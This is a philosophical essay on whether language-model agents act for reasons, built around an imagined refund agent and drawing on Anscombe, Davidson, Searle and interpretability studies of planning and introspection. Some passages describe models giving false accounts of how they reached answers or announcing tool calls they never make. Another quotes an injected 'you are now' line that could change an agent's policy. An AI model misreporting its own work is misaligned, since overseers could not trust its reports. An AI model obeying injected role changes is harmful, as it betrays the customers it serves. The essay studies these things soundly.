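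Interventions gave weaker results than probes. The researchers patched in activations from a grid where the agent or goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choice only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the grid's tokens or the tokens just before the move. Patching a single layer at the kind of tokens from which the probes had decoded the map had no effect. Okcu and colleagues had similar trouble steering the same model in their maze. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the map and the plan cause the moves.

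### Forward search

How much looking ahead would be enough? The philosopher Patrick Butlin proposes a standard in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*. He argues that a system is capable of a form of action for reasons if it uses a model of its environment for *forward search*, the simulating and comparing of action sequences found in model-based reinforcement learning. It chooses the sequence with the best predicted result:

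$$\arg\max_{a_1, \ldots, a_n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} r(s_k, a_k), \qquad s_{k+1} = m(s_k, a_k)$$

Here $s_k$ is the situation at step $k$, $m$ predicts the next situation from the current one and the action, and $r$ is the value of taking that action there.

Suppose the customer whose shoes are too small would accept either a refund or a larger pair. The agent values a refund at 0.6, an exchange at 1 if the larger pair is in stock, and a failed exchange at 0. If it predicts that the pair is available, it chooses the exchange. If it reads that the pair has sold out, the predicted value of an exchange drops to 0 and it chooses the refund, even if it has never attempted an exchange for an out-of-stock item. A system that only repeats what has earned rewards before might have to fail at such an exchange before it learned to choose the refund. Butlin's standard is attractive because the predicted result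 counts in favour of the action, and the agent's choice changes when its prediction changes.

None of the findings so far demonstrate a search of this kind. Claude had several candidate rhymes active at once, but the evidence doesn't show that it predicted how each line would turn out and compared the results. The candidates may have become active because they rhyme, and then competed. In the grid, researchers could read a rough map and part of a route, but not any routes the model had considered and rejected. *Axes of planning in LLMs partial lit review* notes that researchers use "planning" to mean several different things. These results support a fairly modest meaning, in which a network represents a later output and that representation affects earlier outputs.

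The search might instead take place in the written reasoning. An agent can write that an exchange would fail because the larger pair has sold out, then that a refund would satisfy the customer, and choose the refund. The network would supply the predictions and the text would hold them for comparison. This counts as search only if the content of the written predictions affects the choice. To test this, one could change only the sentence about stock, so that it says the larger pair is available, and see whether the agent switches to the exchange. One could then change only an irrelevant sentence and check that the agent still chooses the refund.

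Forward search is probably neither necessary for acting for a reason nor enough for acting as people do. A clerk who has handled hundreds of duplicate charges can refund another because it is a duplicate, without imagining what would happen otherwise. Chess programs have searched ahead for decades, yet Davidson denied that they even play chess. Butlin's claim is compatible with this because he credits such systems only with *a form* of action for reasons.

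### Whether the inner role is enough

Some researchers use "intention" very loosely. *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) applies it to a model's whole internal state before it produces output. In this sense every output has an intention behind it, so finding one is no evidence either way about whether the model acted for a reason.

Williams's list sets a much higher standard, but it doesn't specify what kind of evidence can show that a state meets it. In *Does ChatGPT have a mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) investigate both internal representations and dispositions to act. They acknowledge that behavioural evidence is more limited for language models than for people, but think researchers' complete access to the network helps make up for this.

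Friedman and Duede object that a list of internal roles can fit more than one state of mind. Their best example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. A clerk who only accepts that a charge is a duplicate might refund 40 euros but want proof before refunding 4,000. If she believed it was a duplicate, the higher stakes alone would not change her view. Suppose the shop's agent has a state that represents the charge as a duplicate and leads to a refund. That state could be either attitude, and to find out which, someone would have to vary the stakes and the evidence and watch what the agent does.

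Friedman and Duede support this with a case from neuroscience. Researchers studied how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals applied across the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mainly served communication, while prey produced more localised ones. When they applied localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed. Friedman and Duede conclude that research on language models should likewise start from behaviour in varied settings, for example by changing the prompt, the tools and how much of the conversation the model can see.

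They are right about commitment. Resistance to reconsideration concerns what happens when circumstances change, so a snapshot of the activations can't reveal it. But the inside of the network still matters, because an agent that sticks to its plan may be committed to it or merely copying its earlier behaviour, and knowing which internal state produced the behaviour would help distinguish the two. Asking the agent would be a poor substitute, although *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models can sometimes identify a concept that researchers have injected into their activations.

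The two kinds of evidence work best together. Suppose engineers find a state that becomes active when the shop's agent decides on a refund. The state should stay active when the customer remarks on the colour of the shoes, but not when she asks for an exchange instead. If the refund tool breaks, it should lead the agent to make a bank transfer. Suppressing the state should stop the agent from pursuing the refund by either route, but the agent should still be able to look up orders and answer questions about shoes.

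## Whether an agent knows what it is doing and why

A clerk who is refunding a payment can say what she is doing without checking the screen. Anscombe built her account of action in *Intention* (1957) around this kind of knowledge, which she called *practical knowledge*. On her view, an action is intentional if the question "Why?", understood as a request for the agent's reason, applies to it.

In *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, Singh describes three ways the question "Why?" can fail to apply. The person may not know what he is doing, as when someone sprays grass killer on his lawn, thinking it is weed killer. The movement may be involuntary, like the jerk of the body as one falls asleep. Or the answer may give only a cause, or evidence that something will happen. If a man says he will go for a run and explains that he has never missed a Tuesday, he is making a prediction, not expressing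 an intention. The question still applies when the answer is "no particular reason", just as the question of how much money someone has in his pocket still applies when the answer is "none". So a person can act intentionally without acting for a reason, but acting for a reason requires knowing what one is doing.

Anscombe denied that reasons are causes. In her example, a man moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water supply, and fills it to poison the people inside. Each later description gives his reason for doing what the one before describes. It is his reason because he understands his movements this way, and this understanding is part of the action rather than a separate state that produces it. She thought that even if someone found a causal link between a belief and an act, we could still ask whether the person acted for the sake of the end. Her account is meant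 to avoid the problem of Davidson's climber, though Singh notes an argument that accounts like hers face a similar problem.

If Anscombe is right, finding the internal state that causes a refund call would not be enough to show that the agent acted for a reason. Experiments would still matter, because a person who understands that they are returning a payment behaves differently from a device that only prints "I am returning a payment", and we need evidence to tell which one the agent resembles.

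### The shopper and the detective

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists say "butter", but the basket contains margarine. The detective should change "butter" to "margarine" on his list. The shopper can't fix his mistake that way, because the mistake is in what he bought, so he has to go back to the shop.

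When the shop's agent writes "I am issuing a refund", the sentence could work like either list. It is a record if the agent writes it after reading "refund issued". If the agent writes it before making the call, there is nothing yet to record, but the sentence could still be only a forecast. The agent's response to an error would show the difference. Suppose the call returns a message that 40 euros of store credit has been issued instead. If the agent only tells the customer about the credit, it has corrected its record. If it also cancels the credit and tries the refund again, as a good clerk would, it has treated its sentence as the shopper treats his list.

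Some models announce a tool call or promise a reminder but never make the call. For Anscombe, the announcement could still express an intention, since a shopper can intend to buy butter and forget it. If the model noticed the missing call and didn't treat it as a mistake, that would be stronger evidence that the announcement expressed no intention.

The agent also seems to know its earlier steps by observation, because it reads them in its context as anyone else could read them in the log. But people rely on notes too. A shopper who reads "butter" on his list learns what to buy, not what he has bought. The harder question for Anscombe is what the agent knows while it is acting. She noted that someone who writes with his eyes shut can usually say what he is writing. Davidson replied with a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. The man doesn't know whether he is succeeding,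 but if he is, he is making ten copies intentionally. This seems right, and it makes the requirement easier for the agent to meet. The agent can't know that the money has moved until a result comes back, but it might know what it is trying to do.

### Expectations that make themselves true

In *Practical Reflection* (1989), the American philosopher J. David Velleman tried to explain how people can know what they are about to do. He argued that an intention is an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment. People want to understand what they are doing, so once the clerk expects to issue the refund, she has a further motive to issue it, because doing something else would puzzle her. She doesn't need prior evidence for the expectation, because she can see that adopting it will make it true. Bratman objected that people can intend things they don't expect to do. An absent-minded cyclist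 may intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while doubting that he will remember.

A language model's predictions also help to make themselves true. If the network gives a refund call a probability of 88 per cent, the program that samples from its output will usually produce that call, which then enters the context. But unlike an agent on Velleman's account, the network simply continues if the program happens to pick the request for a receipt instead. A clerk who expected to issue a refund and found herself typing a request for a receipt would stop and wonder why.

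The written announcement comes closer to what Velleman describes. Writing "I am issuing a refund" makes the call more likely, because models have learned, to some extent, to do what they announce. This tendency might play part of the role that Velleman gave to the desire for self-understanding. The agent would still need to form the expectation because of the considerations that favour a refund, and to correct its action when it does not match the expectation.

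Training affects this too. When a model learns to predict existing text, any mismatch counts as an error in the prediction, as it does for the detective. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, investigated whether later training changes this. They measured how uncertain a model is about the next token by its *entropy*:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. An 88 to 12 split between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.37, and a 98 to 2 split about 0.10. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text. Those two kinds of text differ in more than who wrote them, so the researchers also had five models each read all five models' replies to the same 20 prompts. Every model had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's. The version of Llama without post-training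 showed no such gap.

Trained models also largely settled on a topic before the first word of an open-ended reply. When the researchers started the reply on a different topic, the model's uncertainty increased. This looks a little like Velleman's puzzled agent, since the reply departed from what the model had predicted, but increased uncertainty doesn't show that the model was trying to get back on course. Part of the effect also has a simpler explanation. The network tracks how surprising the latest token was, and unsurprising text makes it more confident about what follows. Even the untrained version of Llama grew more confident over time when the researchers had it generate predictable text.

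### Asking a model whether it meant a word

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a more direct test. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, gave Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He filled in the model's reply himself with a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say it or if it was an accident. The models usually called it an accident.

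Lindsey then steered the network's activations on the original sentence towards "bread", using a direction he had taken from the prompt "Tell me about bread". The model was now more likely to accept "bread" as intended, and it made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. He tested 50 pairs of sentences and words on nine standard Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, but many of the others showed it to some degree. Steering towards "bread" only after the reply, while the model processed the question, had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to check the word against what it was computing earlier, not just judge whether "bread" is a sensible reply.

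In a related experiment, he told the models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. The standard models never falsely claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 seemed to notice the injection in 2 of 50 answers.

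Accepting the planted word may not be a complete mistake, because the planted activations would probably have made the model more likely to say "bread" anyway. Still, a model that compares a word with an earlier state has a kind of evidence about itself. Anscombe's clerk decides to issue the refund and so knows that she is issuing it, without examining an earlier state of her mind.

G. and Lindsey (2026) found that models can report, when asked, that someone else has written part of their reply. But these reports rely on a different mechanism from the one that makes a model more confident when continuing its own text, and the model uses it only when it is about to answer the question. A model's ability to say afterwards "I didn't write that" may therefore be weak evidence about what it knows while it is writing.

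### Noticing that something is odd

A model might also pass the injection test without examining its own states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that whenever Lindsey altered a model's activations to inject a concept, the model was also in an unusual state. They added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models frequently reported an injection in this condition too, even when instructed to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. They could not test the Claude models Lindsey used, so their result doesn't show that Opus 4.1 would make the same mistake.

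They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. In one experiment, the label depended on whether the model relied more on a fact it had learned or on a false claim in the prompt. A simple classifier given only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", did as well as the models or better, so success in such a test doesn't require special access to oneself. On one set of labels, the classifier scored 57 per cent and Gemma 3 scored 48.

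*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) uses another control, in which a model reads a transcript of the experiment and judges whether the model in it received an injection. If the reader can tell as easily as the model in the experiment, that model's answer doesn't show special access. Similarly, if another model can explain the refund from the log as well as the shop's agent can, the agent's explanation is no evidence that it knows its reasons in a way that others don't.

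Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own states *as* its own. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large would be accurate without doing that. Their standard suits theories on which people know their minds through a kind of inner sense. They acknowledge that on other theories, a person answers "Do I believe the charge is a duplicate?" by considering whether it is one. Action plausibly works in a similar way. When asked why she is paying, the clerk thinks about the charge rather than her own mind. A model could answer in this way without any inner monitor, so the criticism counts more against claims of introspection than against practical knowledge. But the agent must then be acting on the charge, not just able to read about it in the record.

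### Knowing the answer but not the method

The best-known case of a model misdescribing how it reached an answer involves addition. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the total, while another computed the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

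The explanation is false, but the error is not clearly about a reason. Anscombe's question is not about the mechanism behind an action, and most people can't say how they remember that 6 and 9 make 15. If the shop's agent refunds two charges of 36 and 59 euros, its reason for paying 95 may be that they add up to 95, however it did the sum. The case does show that a model's fluent account of a process need not be based on that process. If the agent's explanations of its refunds are produced the same way, they are poor evidence of its reasons.

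Later work suggests which internal states a model can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states that make a model more likely to say a particular word at some point, whether or not it is about to say it. For each layer of the network, they calculated the average effect of a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ on the final layer, now or later in the text:

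$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The average covers many positions $t$ and $t'$ and a thousand prompts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the step that turns final activations into token scores gives a direction for every word in the vocabulary. The researchers use the term *J-space* for the states that a few of these directions can express. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the network's activations at any layer.

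In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Replacing "soccer" with "rugby" in the J-space made the model answer "rugby". The researchers also split representations of whole concepts into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the part inside put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest, even though the rest made up about 93 per cent of the representation.

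A model can also use information outside the J-space. Claude can keep the lines of a passage the same width, which requires tracking their length in characters. The researchers gave it one such passage with different tasks and, for each task, replaced any count in the forties in the J-space with one in the sixties.

| Task | Is the count in the J-space? | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage with lines of the same width | No | None |
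| State the length of a line | Yes | The answer changes from 46 to 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes, in more places | The answer changes from F to S |

The model can therefore act on one representation of a fact and report from another. A well-practised refund by the shop's agent could likewise depend on information about the duplicate that is outside the J-space, and the agent might load that information into the J-space only when someone asks why it paid. Its answer could be correct but would not come from the state that led to the call.

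A model's reports seem more closely connected to what it actually uses when it has to reason. To say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model must first work out that the animal is a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed its answer from 8 to 6. In another prompt, which was closer to a decision about a tool, the model had to repeat or switch its last choice depending on whether the outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". The J-space contained words for the right strategy, and swapping them reversed the choice. This suggests that an agent weighing a duplicate charge against a bank reversal could report some of what it is using to decide.

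The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the relevant concepts from the J-space largely undid the improvement. This result bears closely on Anscombe's question because it connects what a model would say if asked with how it behaves without being asked.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues are largely persuaded that some states have this special role. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists whose theory inspired the work, compare the gap between how Claude does arithmetic and how it explains it to the mistakes people make about themselves, though they say the parallel still needs better evidence.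 Patrick Butlin and three co-authors are unsure whether the reportable states form a single system. They also warn that the method depends on single tokens, while many concepts, probably including "duplicate charge", need several.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swapping words weakly shifted the model's reports in the expected direction. The tests on arithmetic and poetry failed, which he thinks could be due to experimental error or to Qwen being a weaker model. The general finding has some independent support, but it is not yet clear how far the details apply beyond Claude.

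### People who explain choices they didn't make

People also misreport why they act. In a study described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right, and 12 per cent chose the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

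In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. Some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

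Lindsey's test with "bread" is similar, and the models did better because they usually rejected the inserted word. But "bread" was a bizarre reply to the sentences he used, whereas the two faces were fairly alike. A fairer comparison would replace a refund in the shop agent's log with a voucher for the same amount and ask the agent why it chose the voucher.

These experiments don't show that people never know their reasons. A pair's position affected whether the shoppers chose it but gave them no reason to prefer it, so their mistake was about a cause. They knew that they were choosing stockings and trying to find the best ones. But the quality they cited can't explain why they picked one pair over an identical one. They seem to have had a reason to choose some pair, but no reason to choose that particular one.

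### How much error is compatible with acting for a reason

Anscombe's view allows agents very little error about their own reasons. She denied that someone who sincerely says "I don't know why I did it" might have a reason "if only he knew it", even if psychoanalysis later persuades him to accept one. As Singh reads her, she must also deny that a person who gives a reason could be acting on a different, unconscious one. Davidson's view allows much more error, because the reason depends on which attitudes caused the action, whether or not the agent knows about them.

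Davidson's view is more plausible here. A clerk may sincerely believe that she refuses a refund because of company policy, when she really refuses it because she resents the customer for shouting. It would be strange if her sincerity guaranteed that policy was her reason. Anscombe's view has a further difficulty when applied to a language model. It gives great authority to the agent's own understanding of what it is doing, but training can produce a convincing answer to "Why?" whether or not the model has that understanding.

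Still, the clerk can be wrong about her motive only because she can generally say what she is doing and is often right about why. If her explanations had no connection with her actions, we would stop treating them as expressions of her point of view. Being wrong about *what* one is doing also matters more than being wrong about why. If the agent "thinks" it is issuing store credit when it calls the refund tool, it isn't returning the payment intentionally, however good its reasons for helping the customer.

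Present models probably fall between these cases. They can usually describe a call correctly, and some of their reports depend on the states they reason with, but they also give false explanations with no sign of doubt. An engineer could test the shop's agent before it makes the call, when there is no result to read, by asking what it is about to do and why, then changing the order record to show a single charge and asking again. If the agent is acting on the duplicate charge and knows it, both its explanation and its call should change.

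## Whether simulated intentions are real ones

A critic could say that an agent that passes every test proposed so far still only simulates acting for a reason. The American philosopher John Searle gave this objection its best-known form in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). Nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, and on this view there is no more reason to expect a simulated intention to be a real one. One answer is that some simulations are examples of the thing they simulate. A program that simulates someone adding 36 and 59 really does add them. The critic has to show that simulating an intention, like simulating a fire, doesn't produce the real thing.

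People who say that an agent "only simulates" intentions may mean that nothing in the agent has meaning of its own, so no consideration can be its reason. They may mean that the model is playing a character, and any intentions belong to the character. Or they may mean that the agent copies what people do without the causes that make people do it. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

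### Symbols and what they are about

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he uses the rules to match the shapes and choose which characters to pass back. His answers could be as good as a native speaker's, but he wouldn't understand any Chinese. He concluded that a program can't produce understanding just by manipulating symbols according to their shape, or, in his terms, that syntax is not enough for semantics. Similarly, someone with the shop agent's weights on paper and an enormous amount of time could work out `refund(4411, 40)` by hand without knowing that there was a customer.

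Searle also distinguished original from *derived intentionality*. A shopping list is about butter only because someone uses it that way, whereas the shopper's wish for butter is about butter whatever anyone else thinks. If a computer's symbols have only derived intentionality, the agent's sentence about the duplicate charge is about that charge only because people read it that way. The agent would then have no belief about the charge, and so no motivating reason.

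Some critics replied that the man is only part of the room and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand. But this shows only that the man wouldn't understand. Strange as it sounds, the memorised program might support an understanding he has no access to. In the agent's case, the man corresponds to the chip multiplying the numbers, and nobody thinks the chip decides on refunds.

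Others suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle thought this would make no difference, since the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and the man could move the arms without knowing it. A tool-calling agent is much like this robot, because its scaffold converts between text and payments. Searle is right that the results reach the model as more symbols, but the eyes also send the brain only nerve impulses. To decide whether such connections make a symbol about something, we need a theory of what makes any internal state about something, and the story of the room doesn't provide one.

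In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem*. He compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more characters. He proposed connecting some basic symbols to the ability to pick out things by sensing them, and building the rest from those. A lookup tool helps ground a model's words, as it helped with Davidson's demand for contact with the world, but it helps more with "charge" than with "shoe". Models that also process images have some help in grounding "shoe".

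### Whether words need an intention behind them

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's words mean nothing because the model lacks the right intentions. A string of letters has no meaning by itself. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention settles whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. Suppose she believes the animal is stuck there, while everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. They think most people would judge that she has said something false, even though her listeners would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat.

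The intention they require can be unconscious. If Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, it is enough that one of these concepts leads her to speak. They argue that language models have nothing equivalent, so readers supply all the meaning, as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like a sentence. If this is right, the sentence "the second charge is a duplicate" doesn't state a consideration, so the agent can't be acting on what it states.

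The weak point is their claim that the model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever thing the word refers to. That is true only at the start of the computation. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that each layer of the network revises a token's vector using the tokens around it. The vector for "bat" in a sentence about caves can therefore come to differ from the one in a sentence about cricket, and that difference can affect what the model writes next. This looks much like the distinction between Sita's two concepts.

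Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that, since training teaches a model to predict tokens, any implicit intention it has can only be to predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call this sort of inference the *redescription fallacy*. The objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does, and the inference leaves out later training with other objectives. The mistake is especially clear for an agent that was rewarded in training when the right customer received the right amount.

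A better argument starts from an imagined community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had exactly the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models respond to statistics and not to meaning. But Davidson's example of the cogs suggests that what is inside a person doesn't settle meaning alone either, which is compatible with the person's words having a meaning. Tools also make the English* case harder to construct. If "refund" meant "charge again", the customer's balance would move the other way after each call, and one would also have to reinterpret the figures to keep the text the same.

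The argument may still succeed in a few cases. Suppose a model writes "A bat is stuck in the window", nothing in the context indicates whether the bat is an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and the model explains the sentence differently in different runs. There may then be no fact about which it meant. When an agent writes about "the second charge" after reading a record with two charges, there are much better grounds for saying what it meant.

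Even if a model has no intentions, its words might get their meaning from human writing. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the view that models only pass on what people have written, as libraries and photocopiers do. They argue that this view can explain how new sentences are meaningful, because the words come from human texts and the model reliably preserves their intelligibility. The view has more trouble explaining new names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed when the Terror ended. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before.

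Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the name's reference to Robespierre could come from the people who gave feedback in training, built the model, wrote the prompt or read the answer. They find a problem with each suggestion, though they think the reader is the most promising source. If the model intended to use the name for Robespierre, that would explain the reference, and they count this as some evidence that models have intentions.

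Agents often name new things. The shop's agent might open a case called K7 for the customer's exchange and use that name in later calls. But this is weaker evidence than the story about Robespierre, because an ordinary ticketing program also numbers new complaints, and we can explain what those numbers refer to by its programmer's intentions.

### What theories of representation require

In the 2026 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models meet the conditions set by the main theories of what makes an internal state represent something. Their main example is a small network that learned to predict Othello moves from lists of moves alone.

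| A state represents something only if | Evidence from networks |
|---|---|
| It carries information about that thing | Probes on the Othello network's activations identified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent |
| It affects behaviour | Editing the internal board changed which moves the network predicted |
| It takes part in recognisable reasoning | The network could work out moves for boards that no legal game can reach |
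| Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents | GPT-3, trained only on text, saw how words for reds match numerical colour values and could then match words for blues |
| Some process selected it for its role | Training keeps changes to the weights that reduce errors |

They conclude that models represent the world, though they also report contrary evidence. For example, the Othello network may choose moves by applying thousands of narrow rules. They admit that a robot vacuum cleaner might partly meet some of the conditions, but think that language models meet them more fully.

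The condition about selection is the most useful one against the charge of derived intentionality. If training strengthened a state in the shop's agent because it tracked duplicate charges, that state could be about duplicate charges even if no engineer had ever noticed it. Engineers chose what the training would reward, but that need not make them the source of the state's meaning. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd, and nobody thinks a sheepdog's perceptions are about sheep only because a farmer interprets them that way.

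To have intentions, an agent must have stable dispositions to act as well as represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reach no verdict on whether language model agents have such dispositions. In favour, they cite programming agents that divide a task into parts, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. Against this, an agent gets its goals from a user's prompt, typically starts each session with no memory of the last, and may have only shallow tendencies from its training that a change of wording can disrupt.

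The first two of these points seem weak. A clerk's goals at work also come from her employer, and a person who can't form lasting memories may still act for reasons during a conversation. Instability is more serious, as Goldstein and Levinstein agree. They suggest that each session may produce a separate agent with its own goals, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the variation. On the second suggestion, the agent would still have intentions, but it would act for different reasons. For example, an agent that refunded a duplicate charge only to please the customer would also refund a valid charge if that pleased her.

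### Whether an intention has to be conscious

If intentions require consciousness, it may be impossible at present to tell whether agents have them, because there is no accepted test for consciousness in machines. Searle argued in 1990 that an unconscious state counts as mental only if its owner could in principle become conscious of it. His reasoning was that a person can want water without wanting H₂O, for example if he has never heard of hydrogen. Searle thought that only the way things seem to that person could settle which he wants, and that no facts about his behaviour or neurons could. On this view, the clerk still has her intention to issue a refund on Friday while she sleeps, but a machine that could never be conscious would have no intentions at all.

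Behaviour can settle more of this than Searle allowed. Suppose order 4411 is also the customer's latest order. An agent that intends to refund order 4411 and an agent that intends to refund her latest order will make the same call, unless she places another order before they act. This difference in their dispositions captures a difference in how they represent the order, and it doesn't depend on how anything seems to them. Searle could reply that some descriptions apply to the same thing in every possible situation, as "water" and "H₂O" are usually thought to do. But wanting water and wanting H₂O would still interact differently with other beliefs, such as a belief about what a bottle labelled "H₂O" contains.

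Another argument is that nothing can matter to a system that feels nothing, so it can't really favour one outcome over another. This has some force, because people's aims are closely connected with what they enjoy, fear and care about. But it may confuse having an aim with having something at stake in it. Davidson's pro-attitudes include a sense of duty, which needn't involve any particular feeling at the time. Lederman and Mahowald go further and hold that, on the view they discuss, belief and intention require neither consciousness nor sentience. Consciousness seems more likely to determine whether things can go well or badly *for* an agent than whether it can intend anything.

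### Playing a character

Even if a model's internal states are about refunds, the intention to issue one might belong to a character the model is simulating. Jacob Andreas's "Language Models as Agent Models" (2022) gives one explanation of how such characters arise. People's beliefs and goals shape what they write, so a model that infers an author's beliefs and goals from the start of a text will predict the rest better. In a small experiment, Andreas trained a network on articles by simulated authors who held conflicting beliefs. Given the beginning of an article, the network tended to continue it in line with the beliefs of one kind of author.

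On Andreas's view, a model represents the beliefs and goals of whoever might have written the text so far. It has no single set of beliefs and goals, because it learned from many authors who disagreed. So when the shop's agent writes that it will refund a duplicate charge, the model may be representing a helpful clerk's intention, just as a novelist can represent a murderer's intention without sharing it.

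In "Role play with large language models" (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds similarly suggest describing a chatbot as playing a part, which lets us use words such as "believes" and "wants" without taking them literally. They add that the model keeps many possible characters open at once and that the conversation gradually narrows them down.

A game of twenty questions illustrates how a chatbot can seem to have made a commitment when it hasn't. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may say it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point in the game, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier answers.

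In a guessing game, a language model can say it has chosen an object when it hasn't settled on one. An agent that says "I've decided to refund the second charge" could likewise be reporting a decision it hasn't made. But an agent can also write the object in its notes before the first question and base its answers on that note. The game shows a lack of commitment in only one way of running a model, so whether an agent is committed to a refund depends on how it runs and what its later steps depend on.

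### When the part involves real money

An actor who hands over stage money has paid nobody, but if the notes are real and the other person keeps them, he has lost his money, whatever part he was playing. Shanahan and colleagues make much the same point about harm when they observe that someone tricked by a chatbot into sending real money will take little comfort in learning that the chatbot was only playing a role.

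Still, real effects don't prove a real intention. If the actor thought the notes were props, he lost his money without intending to. An agent might likewise issue a refund as a move in a story, and nothing in its network might distinguish a live payment system from a pretend one. Engineers could investigate this by telling the agent in some runs that payments are live and in others that they are part of a test. If it checked the order record more carefully when told that payments were live, that would be some evidence that it treats them as real, though it might only be playing a clerk who is careful with real money.

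Real tools also constrain how an agent can play a role, because it has to respond to whatever they return. In a play, a payment succeeds because the author wrote that it does, but a real payment system might decline the transfer or return a record that shows only one charge. To keep playing a competent clerk, the agent has to find out which charges are duplicates and get money to the right people. Its performance then includes most of what a clerk does when she acts for a reason.

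The comparison with actors is also imperfect because an actor has aims of his own. An actor who plays a clerk is on stage for reasons such as earning a wage, so we can say that he doesn't share the clerk's intentions. On the role-play account, the model need not have any such aims of its own. If the character's goals control what the agent does, including what it does when something goes wrong, the agent may have no other intentions that would make the character's "only a role".

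The objection is still right that a sentence in the prompt can sometimes replace the character. A human clerk who read "you are now a clerk who never gives refunds" at the bottom of a complaint would dismiss it. An agent that changed its policy because of such a message would have had only a shallow commitment to returning duplicate payments.

### Which thing would be the agent

If someone issued the refund for a reason, it is not obvious who or what that was.

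| Candidate | In its favour | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | They hold any lasting disposition to refund duplicate charges | They contain nothing about order 4411, and the same weights serve many conversations with opposite aims |
| One running instance | It processes the order record and produces the call | It ends with the task, and another instance might decide differently |
| The character | It describes how the agent behaves, and can survive a change of model | A description can't move money |
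| The model and scaffold together | Between them they store notes, carry out calls and receive results | It is unclear where the system stops, since the payment system is also part of the process |

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, rules out the abstract model, such as "GPT-4", as the agent because abstract things don't cause anything. He assumes that the agent is a physical copy of the model running on a server, but allows that each chat session might count as a separate agent.

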